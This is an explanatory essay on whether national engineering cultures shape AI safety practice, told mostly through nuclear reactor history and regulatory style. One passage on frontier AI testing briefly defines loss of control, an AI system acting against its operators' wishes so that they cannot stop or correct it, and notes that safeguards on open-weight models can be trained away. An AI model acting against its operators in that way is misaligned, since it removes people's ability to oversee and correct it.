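# Do National Engineering Cultures Produce Divergent AI Safety Practices?

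## What is a national engineering culture, and what counts as a difference in safety practice?

An engineering culture is the habits, training, values and working rules that a group of engineers shares and passes on. Historians call it a national engineering culture when the group is a whole country's profession, and they have used the idea to help explain why countries such as France and the Soviet Union built different machines from the same physics. Artificial intelligence again raises the question of how national culture affects engineering. A small number of companies and institutes, most of them in the United States and China, train the most capable AI models, and governments are trying to agree on what those developers must do to keep the models safe.

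If safety practice differs by country, governments can agree on a rule and still see it applied in different ways. Suppose a treaty requires every developer to test a model "thoroughly" before release. Engineers in one country may take this to mean running a fixed list of tests and filing the results, while engineers in another may think they are expected to argue with the regulator about which tests are worth running. Both groups would believe they were complying, and each might suspect the other of cheating.

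Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026) argue in *How national narratives drive AI policy* that American, Chinese and European AI policies are diverging because each rests on a national narrative, a story about who a people are and what their government's role in technology should be. They also expect narrow technical problems to offer common ground, so they do not treat these narratives as determining everything. Their subject is policy, and whether the engineers who work under those policies test and release models differently is a separate matter that is harder to observe.

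### Engineers, organisations and national visions

Scholars often contrast French, British and German engineering. In *Engineering Cultures*, Downey and Lucena (2005) illustrate the high status of France's elite engineers with the Bastille Day parade in Paris, which is led by second-year students of the École Polytechnique, the top French engineering school. The training of these elite engineers prizes advanced mathematics above all else. British engineers came up through apprenticeship, trusted practical knowledge and struggled for status in a society that looked down on manual work. In Germany, precision, measured in close tolerances, became the mark of good engineering.

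These are patterns, and many individuals do not fit them. Downey and Lucena warn that engineers within one country may differ from each other more than they differ from foreigners. They therefore treat a national culture as a dominant "code of meaning" that everyone who trains or works in the country has to respond to. For example, a French student who finds mathematical theory tedious is still tested on it in the entrance examination for the elite schools.

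Not every country develops its own style in every field. *Knowledge and Professional Identity in Engineering* (Downey and Lucena, 2004) describes a comparison of German and French diesel engineers between 1920 and 1940 by the historians Mikael Hård and Andreas Knie. The Germans were intent on defining the diesel as a German machine and seem to have deliberately avoided foreign patents. French firms licensed designs from several foreign companies, then copied and improved them. Hård and Knie had expected to find a national style in each country but found one only in Germany.

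Safety culture is a narrower idea. It means the shared attitudes and behaviour towards safety within one organisation, so two power stations in the same country can have quite different safety cultures. An expert group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in 1986, in its report on the Chernobyl accident. The group's later IAEA report, *Safety Culture* (1991), defines it as whatever in an organisation and its people gives nuclear safety the attention it deserves, ahead of everything else. This covers both attitudes and structures. The group thought good procedures were not enough if staff followed them mechanically. It also expected every organisation to reply, "But this is what we do already", so it added a long list of questions for self-examination.

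The group conceded that the term had no agreed meaning. It still has none, according to *What is safety culture?*, a guide from RSSB, the British rail safety body. The guide lists several definitions, the plainest of which is the Confederation of British Industry's, "The way we do things around here".

Both kinds of culture belong to the people who do the work. In *Containing the Atom*, Jasanoff and Kim (2009) study something wider, which they call "sociotechnical imaginaries". *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, by Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling, defines these as "imagined forms of social life and social order" that centre on scientific and technological projects. An imaginary is, in simple terms, a country's shared picture of the future that a technology will bring. The US government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a nuclear technology that might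 get out of control and needed "containment". The South Korean picture was "atoms for development". Jasanoff and Kim trace the two countries' very different responses to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to these pictures. An imaginary may shape what ministers and the public ask of engineers, but it doesn't determine how an engineer carries out an inspection.

### Styles of regulation and kinds of rule

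Regulatory style is the usual way a country's regulators make and enforce rules. The best-known comparison is David Vogel's 1986 book on environmental regulation in Britain and the United States. *What Makes Uncle Sammy Sue?*, a 1988 review by the political scientist Robert Kagan, summarises Vogel's findings. British inspectors settled pollution limits in private talks with companies and almost never prosecuted. American agencies wrote detailed national rules, defended them in court and could threaten penalties of up to $25,000 for each day of excess emissions. Kagan later named the American pattern "adversarial legalism". In *Regulation in a Litigious State*, an interview with The Regulatory Review, he defines it as making policy and settling disputes through legal contests dominated by the parties and their lawyers.

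Coglianese (2017), in *Style Matters*, notes that scholars use the word "style" to describe a country's legal system, individual enforcement officials and the managers of a firm. One inspector's strictness is therefore weak evidence that the country's legal system is strict.

Prescriptive regulation tells the engineer which method or design feature to use, while goal-setting regulation states the result and leaves the engineer to show that the design achieves it. Penny, Eaton and colleagues, in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, illustrate the difference with a cliff. A prescriptive rule requires a rail one metre high at the edge. A goal-setting rule requires only that people do not fall off, so the landowner could put up a fence, plant a thick hedge or move the footpath.

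Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes its approach as primarily goal-setting, and argues that this lets firms control risks in the cheapest effective way and adopt new technology. But it also makes compliance harder to check. Anyone with a tape measure can check whether a rail is the required height, while judging whether a firm's chosen measure meets a goal takes expertise and some trust in the firm.

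Many real rules fit neither description neatly. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of an American study of high-hazard industries, classifies rules by whether they govern means or ends, and by whether they target one cause of harm or the whole problem. An order to fit a particular valve governs means and targets one cause. A duty to run a safety management programme also governs means, but it targets the whole problem. Regulators often call this second sort of rule "goal-based" or "performance-based" because the firm picks its own precautions, yet the rule prescribes in some detail how the firm must manage itself. A law that required AI developers to write a risk policy, follow it and revise it every year would be a rule of this sort, because it would dictate a good deal about management without setting a limit on the risk.

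### Four levels of difference

Countries can differ in their stated principles, their written rules, what their engineers do, and the results. Evidence about one of these levels is poor evidence about the next.

Stated principles are what governments and companies say they are trying to achieve. In July 2024, Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* reported that there was no global consensus even on what AI safety meant. China defined the risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security. Canada, the United States, Britain and the European Union shared a broadly risk-based approach but set the boundaries between risk levels differently. Written rules turn principles into statutes, technical standards and company policies. Safety practice itself covers which tests engineers run, how long they spend on them,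 and who can stop a launch. Results are the accidents, injuries and losses that occur or are avoided.

Shipping illustrates the kind of difference to look for, in which two countries have virtually the same written rules but different ways of working under them. When goods arrive damaged, the shipper, the ocean carrier and the dockside handling company may dispute who pays. Dutch and American law on these disputes was virtually the same when Kagan asked about it in the 1980s, because both reflected an international convention. Yet a Dutch representative of a transatlantic line told him that a claim cost far more in lawyers' fees if the cargo was in New York. He said negotiation in Rotterdam was "more human, more fair", while New Yorkers tended to see what they could get away with. This is an anecdote, and the few other people Kagan asked were also Dutch. Whether cargo owners in either port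 end up better compensated is a separate question about results.

Practice is usually the hardest of the four levels for an outsider to see. Principles and rules are mostly public. Results are also visible, but they give little guidance where disasters are rare, since a careless operator can go years without an accident.

In AI, a frontier developer is a company or institute that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. Many publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them, such as tightening security or holding back a release. The tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. Testers might check whether a model can break into a practice computer network, or question it on the laboratory steps towards a biological weapon. They sometimes use a version without the usual refusals,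 so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Testers also look for signs that could point to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. If the results are acceptable, the developer may choose a staged release, first to staff or a few outside testers and then to wider groups, with the option of pulling back at each step. The developer must also decide whether to release the weights, the trained parameters that make the model work. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, which helps outside researchers study it, but the developer cannot recall the copies, and users can train the safeguards away. Two developers with nearly identical frameworks may still differ a great deal in practice, for instance in how they respond to a worrying result two days before a launch.

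### Four rival explanations

If engineers in two countries work differently, shared values may be one reason. People learn from their families, schools and colleagues what good work is and how far to trust authority, and they bring those views to their jobs. Some researchers try to measure such values with surveys. Vogel's account of British regulation tends toward an explanation based on values. As Kagan retells it, British industrialists wanted acceptance as gentlemen and deferred to well-educated civil servants, while American executives considered civil servants their inferiors.

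Another account attributes national differences to institutions such as ministries, laws, training systems and ownership, and gives little weight to temperament. The historian Eda Kranakis found sharply different engineering cultures in nineteenth-century France and America, with the French building on mathematical theory and the Americans on experiment. According to Downey and Lucena, she traced these cultures to social and institutional factors, such as the French hierarchy of elite schools that led to state jobs, rather than to national character. Kagan gives an example from medical negligence. An American patient's lawyer would pay the cost of investigating a claim, a patient who lost did not owe the doctor's legal expenses, and no national health service guaranteed future care. In England, all three conditions were reversed. These differences can explain why Americans sued more often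 without assuming that they were quarrelsome by nature.

A single company also has its own managers, history and habits, which it may take abroad. *Societal Effect, Organizational Effect and Globalization* (1994) argues that researchers had exaggerated the traditional contrasts between countries, partly because multinational companies were spreading their preferred methods across borders. The sociologists Peter Meiksins and Chris Smith, whose comparison of engineers in six countries Downey and Lucena also discuss, gave more weight to national differences. They rejected explanations based wholly on culture, but they also denied that the common pressures of capitalism would push every country towards one way of organising technical work.

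Finally, circumstances include resources, markets and customers. The historian Thomas Hughes compared early electricity supply in three cities. Chicago and Berlin each had a few large power stations in the centre, while London had many small ones scattered across the city. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), Hughes attributed the contrast partly to the economic interests of large potential customers. He also pointed to the reach of municipal authority, which is an institution. Real cases often mix categories in this way.

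The explanations can be told apart because they lead to different expectations about variation inside a country and about the pace of change.

| Explanation | Differences within a country | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Small: engineers behave alike across firms and industries, even under different regulators | Slow, over a generation or more; old habits outlast new laws |
| Institutions | Large between industries that have different regulators, training or owners | Fairly quick after a new law, ministry or owner |
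| The single organisation | Large even between rival firms under the same law | Follows new managers, a merger or an accident at the firm |
| Circumstances | Large between firms or regions with different resources and customers | Follows prices, supplies and competition |

American strip mining is a first example of such a test. Federal inspectors in the Appalachians enforced the land-restoration law strictly and issued many citations, while inspectors from the same agency, working under the same law on the Western plains, issued far fewer. The study Kagan cites for this attributes the difference to the mines: the Western inspectors dealt with a few large corporations that they visited regularly, and the Appalachian inspectors dealt with many small firms that could barely afford to comply. Neither a uniform national culture nor national law can explain the difference, which seems to come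 from the inspectors' circumstances.

The timing suggests a different explanation. Americans may well have distrusted big business and government all along, but the combative American style had mostly appeared in the twenty years before Kagan wrote. For some eighty years before that, state and local regulators had been largely cooperative. He argued that politics had changed. Well-funded advocacy groups arose in the late 1960s, and the division of power among Congress, the president and the courts gave them many places to press for strict rules. He also cited a study of job-safety enforcement by fifty state-level agencies. Accident rates had some effect on how many serious citations and fines an agency issued, but the strength of organised labour, measured by the frequency of safety complaints, had a much larger effect.

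That seems to favour institutions over values, but Kagan has since shifted the emphasis. Asked by The Regulatory Review why lawsuits matter so much in American regulation, he named political culture, particularly mistrust of government bureaucracy, as the most important factor. The two answers are compatible. His 1988 essay already held that a fragmented political system encourages people to treat law as a weapon, and people who think that way will go on to write laws that invite more litigation. Kranakis similarly argued that institutions had produced the French and American engineering cultures, which then helped shape each country's industrial development. When causes reinforce each other in this way, much of the evidence lies in the order of events. A shift in attitudes that comes only after a new law takes effect supports the institutional explanation, while habits that survive the law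 point to shared values.

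## Why did countries build different reactors from the same physics?

Nuclear power allows this kind of test because the order of events is well documented and the physics was the same everywhere. In the 1950s, engineers in several countries built very different machines to make electricity by splitting uranium atoms. British and French reactors used gas to carry the heat away, and American ones used ordinary water. Canada chose heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. The Soviet Union built two quite different types at the same time.

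When an atom of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it splits and releases heat and more neutrons, which can split further atoms. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting and then turns into plutonium, which can be used in bombs. Slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235, so the reactors described here need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. They also need a coolant to carry off the heat, which makes steam to drive a turbine. The moderator affects which fuel will work. Graphite and heavy water absorb so few neutrons that a reactor can run on natural uranium. Ordinary water, which engineers call light water, absorbs more, so a light-water reactor needs enriched uranium, which contains a higher share of uranium-235. In the early 1950s, a country that wanted enriched uranium had to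 build its own enrichment plant, which took years.

### Two French reactors

After the war, two French state bodies shared responsibility for nuclear power. The Commissariat à l'Énergie Atomique (CEA), the atomic energy commission, was founded in 1945. It answered to no particular ministry and was exempt from the financial controls that applied to other state enterprises. Électricité de France (EDF), the national electricity utility, was created in 1946 when parliament nationalised the private power companies, and it had to account for its spending to the finance ministry. *Political Designs* (Hecht, 2019) compares two early reactors, G2 at Marcoule, which the CEA financed, and EDF1 at Chinon, which EDF financed. The two bodies worked together on both because France lacked the money and the people for separate programmes. Most of their senior officials belonged to the state engineering corps,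 which recruited almost entirely from the École Polytechnique. If a shared national training determined French engineers' designs, the two reactors should have been much alike.

The CEA chose the basic reactor type in 1951, before EDF had any real part in the programme. France had natural uranium, and nobody would sell it enriched uranium. A natural-uranium reactor could also produce plutonium for weapons. No French government had decided to build a bomb, but the CEA's steering committee aimed to produce 15 kilograms of plutonium within five years, without specifying what it was for. The committee then had to choose a moderator. Physicists preferred heavy water, which absorbs fewer neutrons, and the CEA had already built research reactors that used it. Engineers argued for graphite because France already manufactured it, whereas a heavy-water plant would be complicated and expensive. An engineer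 who worked on the early designs suggested to Hecht that politics also played a part, because many of the people with heavy-water experience were Communists and choosing graphite made it easier to keep them away from a project that might supply a bomb.

G2's design followed from the wish for plutonium. If plutonium stays too long in a running reactor, some of it changes into heavier forms that can make a bomb explode unpredictably. The CEA's chemical process for extracting plutonium could not separate these forms, so the fuel had to come out early. Its engineers calculated that no fuel slug, a short uranium rod sealed in an aluminium can, should stay in the reactor for more than 250 days. But the core had 1,200 channels, each holding up to 28 slugs, and shutting the reactor down to empty them one by one would have taken too long. The CEA therefore asked for a machine that could change the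 fuel while the reactor was running. The contractor designed a crane-mounted device, encased in 56 tons of metal and concrete, that connected to one channel at a time and pushed fresh slugs in so that the used ones fell out.

All this made G2 a poor power station. A utility wants fuel to stay in the core until it has given up as much heat as possible. The CEA also wanted to run G2 at full power all the time to make more plutonium. The grid could not always absorb the output, so EDF's engineers had to add equipment to get rid of surplus heat. Because the aluminium cans could not withstand high temperatures, the carbon dioxide coolant had to pass through the core very fast. The blowers therefore used a lot of electricity, and the gas came out too cool for efficient generation. On a good day G2 produced 25 megawatts. The CEA called EDF's part of the plant the "energy recuperation installation",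 and EDF's engineers did not always hear about design changes that affected it.

When EDF began work on its own reactor in July 1955, it asked the CEA for a preliminary design and received one based heavily on G2. EDF's engineers kept the natural uranium, graphite and carbon dioxide but changed almost everything else.

| | G2 | EDF1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Plutonium | Electricity |
| Electrical output | 25 megawatts at best | 60 megawatts planned |
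| Changing the fuel | While running | While stopped |
| Fuel channels | Horizontal | Vertical |
| Gas pressure | 15 bars | 25 bars |
| Pressure vessel | Prestressed concrete | Steel |
| Heat exchangers | Outside the reactor building | Next to the pressure vessel |
| Reactor building | Protection from the weather | Spherical containment structure |

Most of these changes saved money or energy. Gas at higher pressure carries more heat, so the blowers did less work. Steel cost less than concrete and could withstand higher temperatures. EDF also found it reassuring that the Americans and the British had already built steel vessels. The CEA had wanted concrete partly because France led other countries in that technique, but that lead mattered much less to EDF. Changing the fuel only when the reactor was stopped made the machine simpler and limited how much weapons-grade plutonium the CEA could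 demand.

EDF1 was in some respects safer than G2. Unlike G2, it had a containment structure, meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. Hot gas rose naturally in its vertical channels, so some cooling would continue if the blowers failed. But the vertical layout also saved pumping power, and EDF wanted that saving anyway. An inspector comparing the two designs might have concluded that EDF's engineers cared more about safety, when much of the difference came from what each reactor was for.

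The CEA and EDF also bought their reactors differently. Pierre Guillaumat, who ran the CEA, and his industrial director, Pierre Taranger, followed what became known as a "policy of champions". For each component they picked the company they considered most advanced, whatever the cost, and they put the chosen firms into a consortium under one lead contractor. For the most difficult nuclear parts, a firm promised only to build a device that would do a certain job, and the contract left the specifications open. EDF split its reactor into parts, invited bids for each one and coordinated the work itself. Its engineers wanted to keep costs down and to keep the knowledge of how to build a reactor in public hands. One of them dismissed Guillaumat and Taranger as "oil men, who dreamed only of private industry".

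Hecht calls such a combination a technopolitical regime. *The Radiance of France*, Auten's review of her book of the same title, quotes her definition, which begins with "linked sets of people, engineering and industrial practices, technological artifacts" and also includes political programmes and the ideology of an institution. These parts support one another. What she calls the nationalist regime included the CEA's freedom from financial controls, its ties to industry, its interest in a bomb and its loading machine. EDF's regime, the nationalised one, was more left-wing and more concerned with the price of electricity. Both institutions wanted France to be great and independent, but they disagreed about how engineers should achieve this.

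Some of the contrast came from rivalry and later faded. Hecht reports that EDF's engineers often assumed their solutions had to be fundamentally different from the CEA's. In the mid-1960s, with EDF's authority over nuclear electricity secure, they designed a later reactor, EDF4, and adapted two features they had rejected ten years earlier, concrete vessels and refuelling during operation, to their own purposes.

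### Two Soviet reactors

The Soviet Union had more fuel than it could use, but most of it was far from the population. Semenov, a Soviet official at the IAEA, writes in his personal account, *Nuclear power in the Soviet Union*, that about 80% of the country's energy resources were in the east, while 75% of its people lived in the European part. Moving fuel west took up about 40% of rail freight. Nuclear stations near the western cities would relieve the railways, and planners had chosen the VVER for them. This is a pressurised-water reactor, in which ordinary water under high pressure is both moderator and coolant, and a single thick steel vessel encloses the core.

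By 1965 Soviet production of reactor vessels had fallen behind. Only one factory could make them to the required standard, and each had to fit on a railway wagon or barge and clear the tunnels and bridges on its route. Supporters of nuclear power had argued for almost two decades before they got new stations into the state's economic plans, and they feared that missing the targets would end the programme.

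NIKIET, a design bureau with long experience of plutonium reactors, offered a way round the bottleneck. Its RBMK used graphite as the moderator and sent ordinary water through more than a thousand separate channels, each with its own fuel, so it needed no giant vessel. Workers could assemble most of it on site from parts that existing factories could make. It also drew on different suppliers from the VVER, so the two types would not compete for the same equipment. The RBMK would produce 1,000 megawatts, far more than the first two VVERs, which had capacities of 210 and 365. The first 1,000-megawatt VVER did not start up until 1980, about seven years after the first RBMK.

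Like G2, the RBMK could refuel while running, so its promoters could also present it as a reserve source of plutonium for the armed forces. This was mostly a selling point. Nothing in the open record indicates that any RBMK added to the military stockpile, and earlier attempts to combine secret military work with civilian power generation on one site had caused constant trouble.

Experts who reviewed the original RBMK design said it needed significant changes. The leadership approved it anyway, and the Kurchatov Institute, the leading nuclear research centre in Moscow, joined NIKIET in redesigning it. Savelii Feinberg, a physicist at the institute and one of the reactor's two lead designers, was still uneasy in 1973. According to a close colleague, he said they would have to return to their calculations and "check and refine" everything. He died a few weeks later, shortly before the first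 unit started up. His successors did not carry out the review, and construction of further units accelerated.

Some Soviet engineers thought the RBMK was safer than a pressurised-water reactor. They argued that an accident was unlikely to affect all its separate channels at once, while trouble in one part of a pressurised-water core could affect the whole core. Designers also added emergency cooling and other safety features to successive units. In 1983 Semenov, a Soviet official, repeated the argument about channels and concluded that "a serious loss-of-coolant accident is practically impossible". But in May of that year Samoylov (1983), a KGB officer, reported that the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl stations were the most dangerous in the country, because the RBMK's design made it practically impossible to add a containment shell. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 proved Semenov wrong about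 the RBMK, though how far Soviet culture was to blame for the accident is a separate question.

Both types came under the same general safety regulations, which took effect in 1973. As Semenov describes them, the regulations were close to goal-setting, an approach most people would associate with Britain rather than the Soviet Union, and they left room for two very different designs.

The typical Soviet reactor also differed between home and abroad. RBMKs produced 64.5% of the country's nuclear electricity in 1980, but the Soviet Union never exported one, even to its closest allies. It recognised that the refuelling system could help a buyer make plutonium for weapons. It exported VVERs instead, and by the start of 1983 thirteen were running in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Finland.

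### How most countries came to use pressurised water

Military needs also shaped the American choice, in this case the navy's. A submarine has little room for a reactor, and a light-water core is compact. The United States could also supply the enriched fuel it needs, because it had built enrichment plants to make its bombs. A comparative study of reactor programmes from NREL, the American renewable energy laboratory, describes the commercial light-water reactor as largely an outgrowth of the navy's submarine programme. According to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*, the team under Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the navy's nuclear work, adapted a reactor designed for the aircraft carrier *Enterprise* to build the power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The station was running in less than four years, and private firms then developed the pressurised-water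 design further.

That early lead may have mattered more than the merits of the design. Cowan (2009), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, uses the industry to illustrate increasing returns, where a technology improves or gets cheaper as more people adopt it. A type that gets ahead early can then stay ahead even if a rival would have been better in the long run. Cowan holds that light water was considered inferior to other technologies and came to dominate largely because it was adopted early and developed heavily.

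France did not adopt the American technology until 1969. EDF had to use natural uranium at home, but an insider's account from the École de Paris du management describes how it learned about the American technology through two Franco-Belgian stations just across the Belgian border or close to it. These were Chooz, ordered in 1958, and Tihange, ordered in 1968. The French company Framatome built reactors under licence from the American firm Westinghouse. Meanwhile, a joint committee of the CEA and EDF spent two years studying American designs and their costs. Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité* reports that EDF found pressurised water reactors about 20% cheaper, even after paying for enrichment. The CEA disputed the figures. EDF's own workers went on strike to defend the French reactor because they feared for their jobs.

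The choice depended on politics as well as cost. President de Gaulle insisted on an independent French design, and according to Works in Progress, the move away from gas-graphite reactors became possible only once Georges Pompidou had replaced him in 1969. Pompidou decided to abandon gas-graphite on 13 November that year. According to a report by the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, the government also appointed new leaders at the CEA and amended the 1945 ordinance that had created it. EDF, which had argued that cheap, reliable electricity was the more patriotic choice, began building two pressurised-water reactors at Fessenheim in 1970.

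One of EDF's new gas-graphite reactors suffered a partial meltdown at around this time. The accident probably did not end the gas-graphite line, since EDF was already arguing for the American reactor on grounds of cost. The workers who cleaned up the damage became national heroes, and Auten describes the accident and the clean-up as drawing attention away from the dispute.

In Russia a far worse accident led to a much slower change. After Chernobyl, engineers modified the remaining RBMKs. They raised the enrichment of the fuel, prevented operators from withdrawing too many control rods and made simulator training compulsory. Yet for many years official strategy still included keeping and even expanding the RBMK line. Planners did not decide to replace the old units with VVERs until the mid-2000s. By then the original case for the RBMK had largely gone, because VVERs had long since reached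 1,000 megawatts. The Soviet government had also tried to overcome the manufacturing bottleneck with Atommash, a giant factory meant to produce standard reactors cheaply. *Nuclear Technopolitics in the Soviet Union and Beyond* (Guth, Lüscher and Richers, 2018) notes that this plan was never fully realised. The accident discredited the RBMK, but having another reactor ready probably also helped Russia replace it.

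France and Russia both ended up building pressurised-water reactors. France bought an American design, while Russia fell back on one of its own. Countries that share a reactor type can still disagree about how to make it safe, as regulators later did over the EPR, a European pressurised-water design.

### What the reactors say about national style

National character is a poor explanation for the differences between G2 and EDF1. French engineers from the same elite schools worked on both reactors in the same decade, and they disagreed on most of the points where they had a choice. French and British engineers trained differently, yet both countries built reactors with natural uranium, graphite and gas. The RBMK, which many people regard as typically Soviet, combined graphite with water cooling, as did the reactors the United States built at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium. In these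 cases, a reactor's purpose is a better guide to its design than its designers' nationality.

Institutions explain more. The CEA could ignore costs because the law exempted it from ordinary financial controls. EDF had to consider them, and in the mid-1950s, after sharp criticism of its spending on dams, it began requiring every project to be economically viable. NREL's study compares institutions instead of countries, and avoids statements such as "the U.S. chose to build a breeder reactor". Separating the institutions from the people who ran them is harder. Guillaumat was a friend of de Gaulle and pushed hard for plutonium while successive governments were still saying publicly that France wanted only peaceful nuclear power. A different head of the CEA, with the same legal freedom, might have built something closer to EDF1.

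An economist could object that these differences are details, since G2 and EDF1 were two versions of one type and the choice of type depended heavily on fuel. France had natural uranium and could not buy enriched uranium, so light water was hardly an option in 1951. France switched to the American light-water reactor once it could buy enriched fuel and that reactor was cheaper. The Soviet RBMK also fits this account, since it was a way around a shortage of steel vessels. Auten similarly complains that Hecht says "far too little" about American policy. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted the sharing of enrichment technology, so France's preference for natural uranium was partly a response to US policy.

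This objection is right about the choice of reactor type, but resources and prices leave much unexplained, including why one French reactor discharged its fuel after 250 days while the other kept it in for as long as possible. The limits on resources and prices were also not purely economic. Enriched uranium was scarce because the United States controlled enrichment technology for military reasons, and light-water reactors were cheap by the late 1960s partly because the US Navy had paid for much of their early development.

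Shared national values probably mattered most in France during the 1960s, when they helped sustain support for the French reactor. De Gaulle wanted independence from the United States, and the CEA and many of EDF's workers defended the French design even when EDF's figures favoured the American one. But the resistance collapsed within months of de Gaulle's departure, much too soon for a whole profession's values to have changed. The desire for national greatness also persisted, since EDF appealed to patriotism to justify the American design. In the Soviet Union, Guth and colleagues observe, nuclear power lent credibility to the official promise that science would soon create universal wealth. That promise helps explain why the state wanted reactors so badly, but it fitted the VVER as well as the RBMK.

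The French case is a reason not to treat one AI developer as typical of its country. A laboratory that builds models for a defence ministry and a company that sells them to the public may hire from the same universities but test for different dangers, because they answer to different people and fear different failures. The history of light-water reactors also suggests that developers everywhere may adopt the same safety method because one rich customer paid for it early, even if better methods exist.

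## Why does the same reactor come out different under different regulators?

G2 and EDF1 served different purposes, so comparing them shows little about how a safety regulator affects a design. A reactor that one manufacturer sells to several countries comes closer to an experiment, because the basic design stays the same while the regulator changes. But the site, owner, suppliers and decade usually change too, and any of them can alter a design.

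### A Soviet reactor with a Western containment

Loviisa, a nuclear plant about 100 kilometres east of Helsinki, has two Soviet VVER-440 reactors, which started up in 1977 and 1980. *Operations experience in Finland*, a 1986 account by Sjoblom and Toivola, engineers at the country's two nuclear plants, reports that several differences between Finnish safety requirements and Soviet practice emerged during the contract talks of 1967 to 1970. The main difference was that Soviet plants of this type had no containment structure. After long studies, the designers added one at Loviisa.

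The reactor's design had not allowed for a containment, so fitting one was hard. The six horizontal steam generators required an unusually wide building. Some components would not have survived the conditions inside an ordinary containment after an accident, and redesigning them would have taken too long. The designers therefore used an ice condenser, in which steam from a broken pipe passes over ice and condenses, which limits the pressure. According to the *History* page of Fortum, the plant's owner, manufacturers built the steel containment and the ice condensers under licence from Westinghouse. The reactor and turbine were Soviet, while the safety, control and automation systems were Western.

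Loviisa also has four sets of emergency cooling pumps and diesel generators, any one of which is enough, and it is considerably more automated than the Soviet plants it was based on. In the doctoral thesis *Introduktionen av kärnkraften i Finland*, Jåfs (2009) adds that Finnish firms made up for a lack of Soviet competence in certain areas. But Sjoblom and Toivola also credit the Soviet designers, who were cautious about pressures and stresses and made many components larger than a Western manufacturer would have. As a result, disturbances develop more slowly and the equipment is under less strain.

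Argonne National Laboratory's *Soviet Nuclear Power Plant Designs*, a 1990s American overview, describes Loviisa as the only plant of its model with Western controls and a containment of this kind.

On paper, the containment clearly makes Loviisa safer, but no accident there has tested it. The plant's routine record is good, with fewer than one emergency shutdown a year by the mid-1980s, but this is weak evidence for the design changes because Finland's Swedish-designed reactors at Olkiluoto also ran well. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Finland* puts the average lifetime output of the country's reactors at over 90% of the maximum, and good operators may deserve much of the credit.

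Finnish requirements later influenced reactors outside Finland. In 1989 Finland and the Soviet Union announced they would develop the VVER-91, a version of the larger VVER-1000 that would meet Finland's strict rules. China then ordered two of them.

### One European design in four countries

EDF and the manufacturer AREVA offered the EPR, a large pressurised-water reactor, to several countries. France chose it for Flamanville 3, Finland for Olkiluoto 3 and Britain for Hinkley Point C, and China has also built it. The regulators' most important disagreement with the designers was over the control systems, which monitor the plant and shut the reactor down automatically if something goes wrong.

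In October 2024 Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) published a review of how far it had changed the Hinkley design. According to ONR (2024), the control and safety systems in the original EPR all ran on software, used technologies developed by the same company, and exchanged a great deal of data. A single hidden bug might therefore disable a safety system and its backup at the same time, which engineers call a common cause failure. The usual defence is diversity, which means building the backup with a different technology so that it is unlikely to share the fault.

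The Finnish, French and British regulators all found this weakness and issued a joint public statement about it, but the remedies differed. Olkiluoto 3 and Hinkley Point C have a hardwired backup, which contains no software. At Flamanville 3, EDF copied some safety functions from one computer system to the other. ONR attributes the French solution to timing, because Flamanville's design was further advanced when the regulators took their joint position.

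Britain also sorts accidents differently, according to *Different Interpretations of Regulatory Requirements* (Carson, 2021), a study for the World Nuclear Association, the industry's international body. In France, Finland and China, designers first consider accidents that begin with a single fault. They analyse these pessimistically, for example by assuming that some safety equipment is out of service for maintenance. Accidents that involve several failures go on a separate list, for which designers may use more realistic assumptions. British guidance sorts accidents by likelihood, regardless of how many failures they involve. Designers can leave initial faults out of the pessimistic analysis if they expect them less than about once in 100,000 years, but some combinations of failures are likely enough to require it.

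At Hinkley this affected the ventilation, which keeps the electronics cool. Carson reports that the British approach led the developer to add chillers and give safety status to two sets of ventilation equipment that had none before. ONR describes the same changes as the developer's own response to a gap in its case, because EDF and AREVA had not shown that the reactor could cope if the ventilation failed. The developer also doubled the protection-system cabinets from 18 to 36. More cabinets give off more heat and so need more ventilation. Two of the four buildings that house the safety systems gained an extra floor.

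Britain and Finland both asked for more than Flamanville had. ONR, the British regulator, objected that the design relied on staff to notice if someone had left a fire door open. EDF and AREVA then proposed door monitoring, which brought Hinkley into line with Olkiluoto. But France is stricter than Finland about how engineers analyse fairly common disturbances. French engineers can mostly count only on safety-grade equipment, while Finnish practice allows more realistic assumptions about what other equipment can do.

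There is little published evidence on China. Carson says that the Chinese approach to listing accidents resembles the French and Finnish one, and that every EPR outside France has a different control architecture from the French version. But Carson does not describe the Chinese system.

### Did British rules cause 7,000 design changes?

In January 2024 NNB GenCo, the EDF company building Hinkley Point C, announced further delays and higher costs. It told local residents that adapting the design to British regulations had required 7,000 changes, 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. By September The Times had written that the regulator "forced" these changes on the developers, as ONR (2024) noted in a public reply.

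ONR could not trace the 7,000 changes in detail, according to its October report. It thinks the figure combines about 5,000 changes from the basic design phase of 2014 to 2018 with about 2,000 from the start of detailed design in 2019. NNB GenCo had no breakdown of the 5,000. It classed only 7% of the later group, roughly 140, as having a significant impact, and that category includes changes that were only expensive or slow to make. Many of the rest would have been small changes, typically to documents.

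During ONR's assessment of the design, which ended in 2012, EDF and AREVA proposed 82 changes. Some were responses to ONR's objections, while others came from experience on other EPR projects or from the 2011 Fukushima accident. The gap between 82 and 7,000 is partly due to how changes are counted, because one agreed change, such as the hardwired backup, leads to many smaller ones as engineers work out the details. ONR was also judging its own conduct, using information from the developer. Still, nothing in its report supports the claim that British regulation required 7,000 separate changes.

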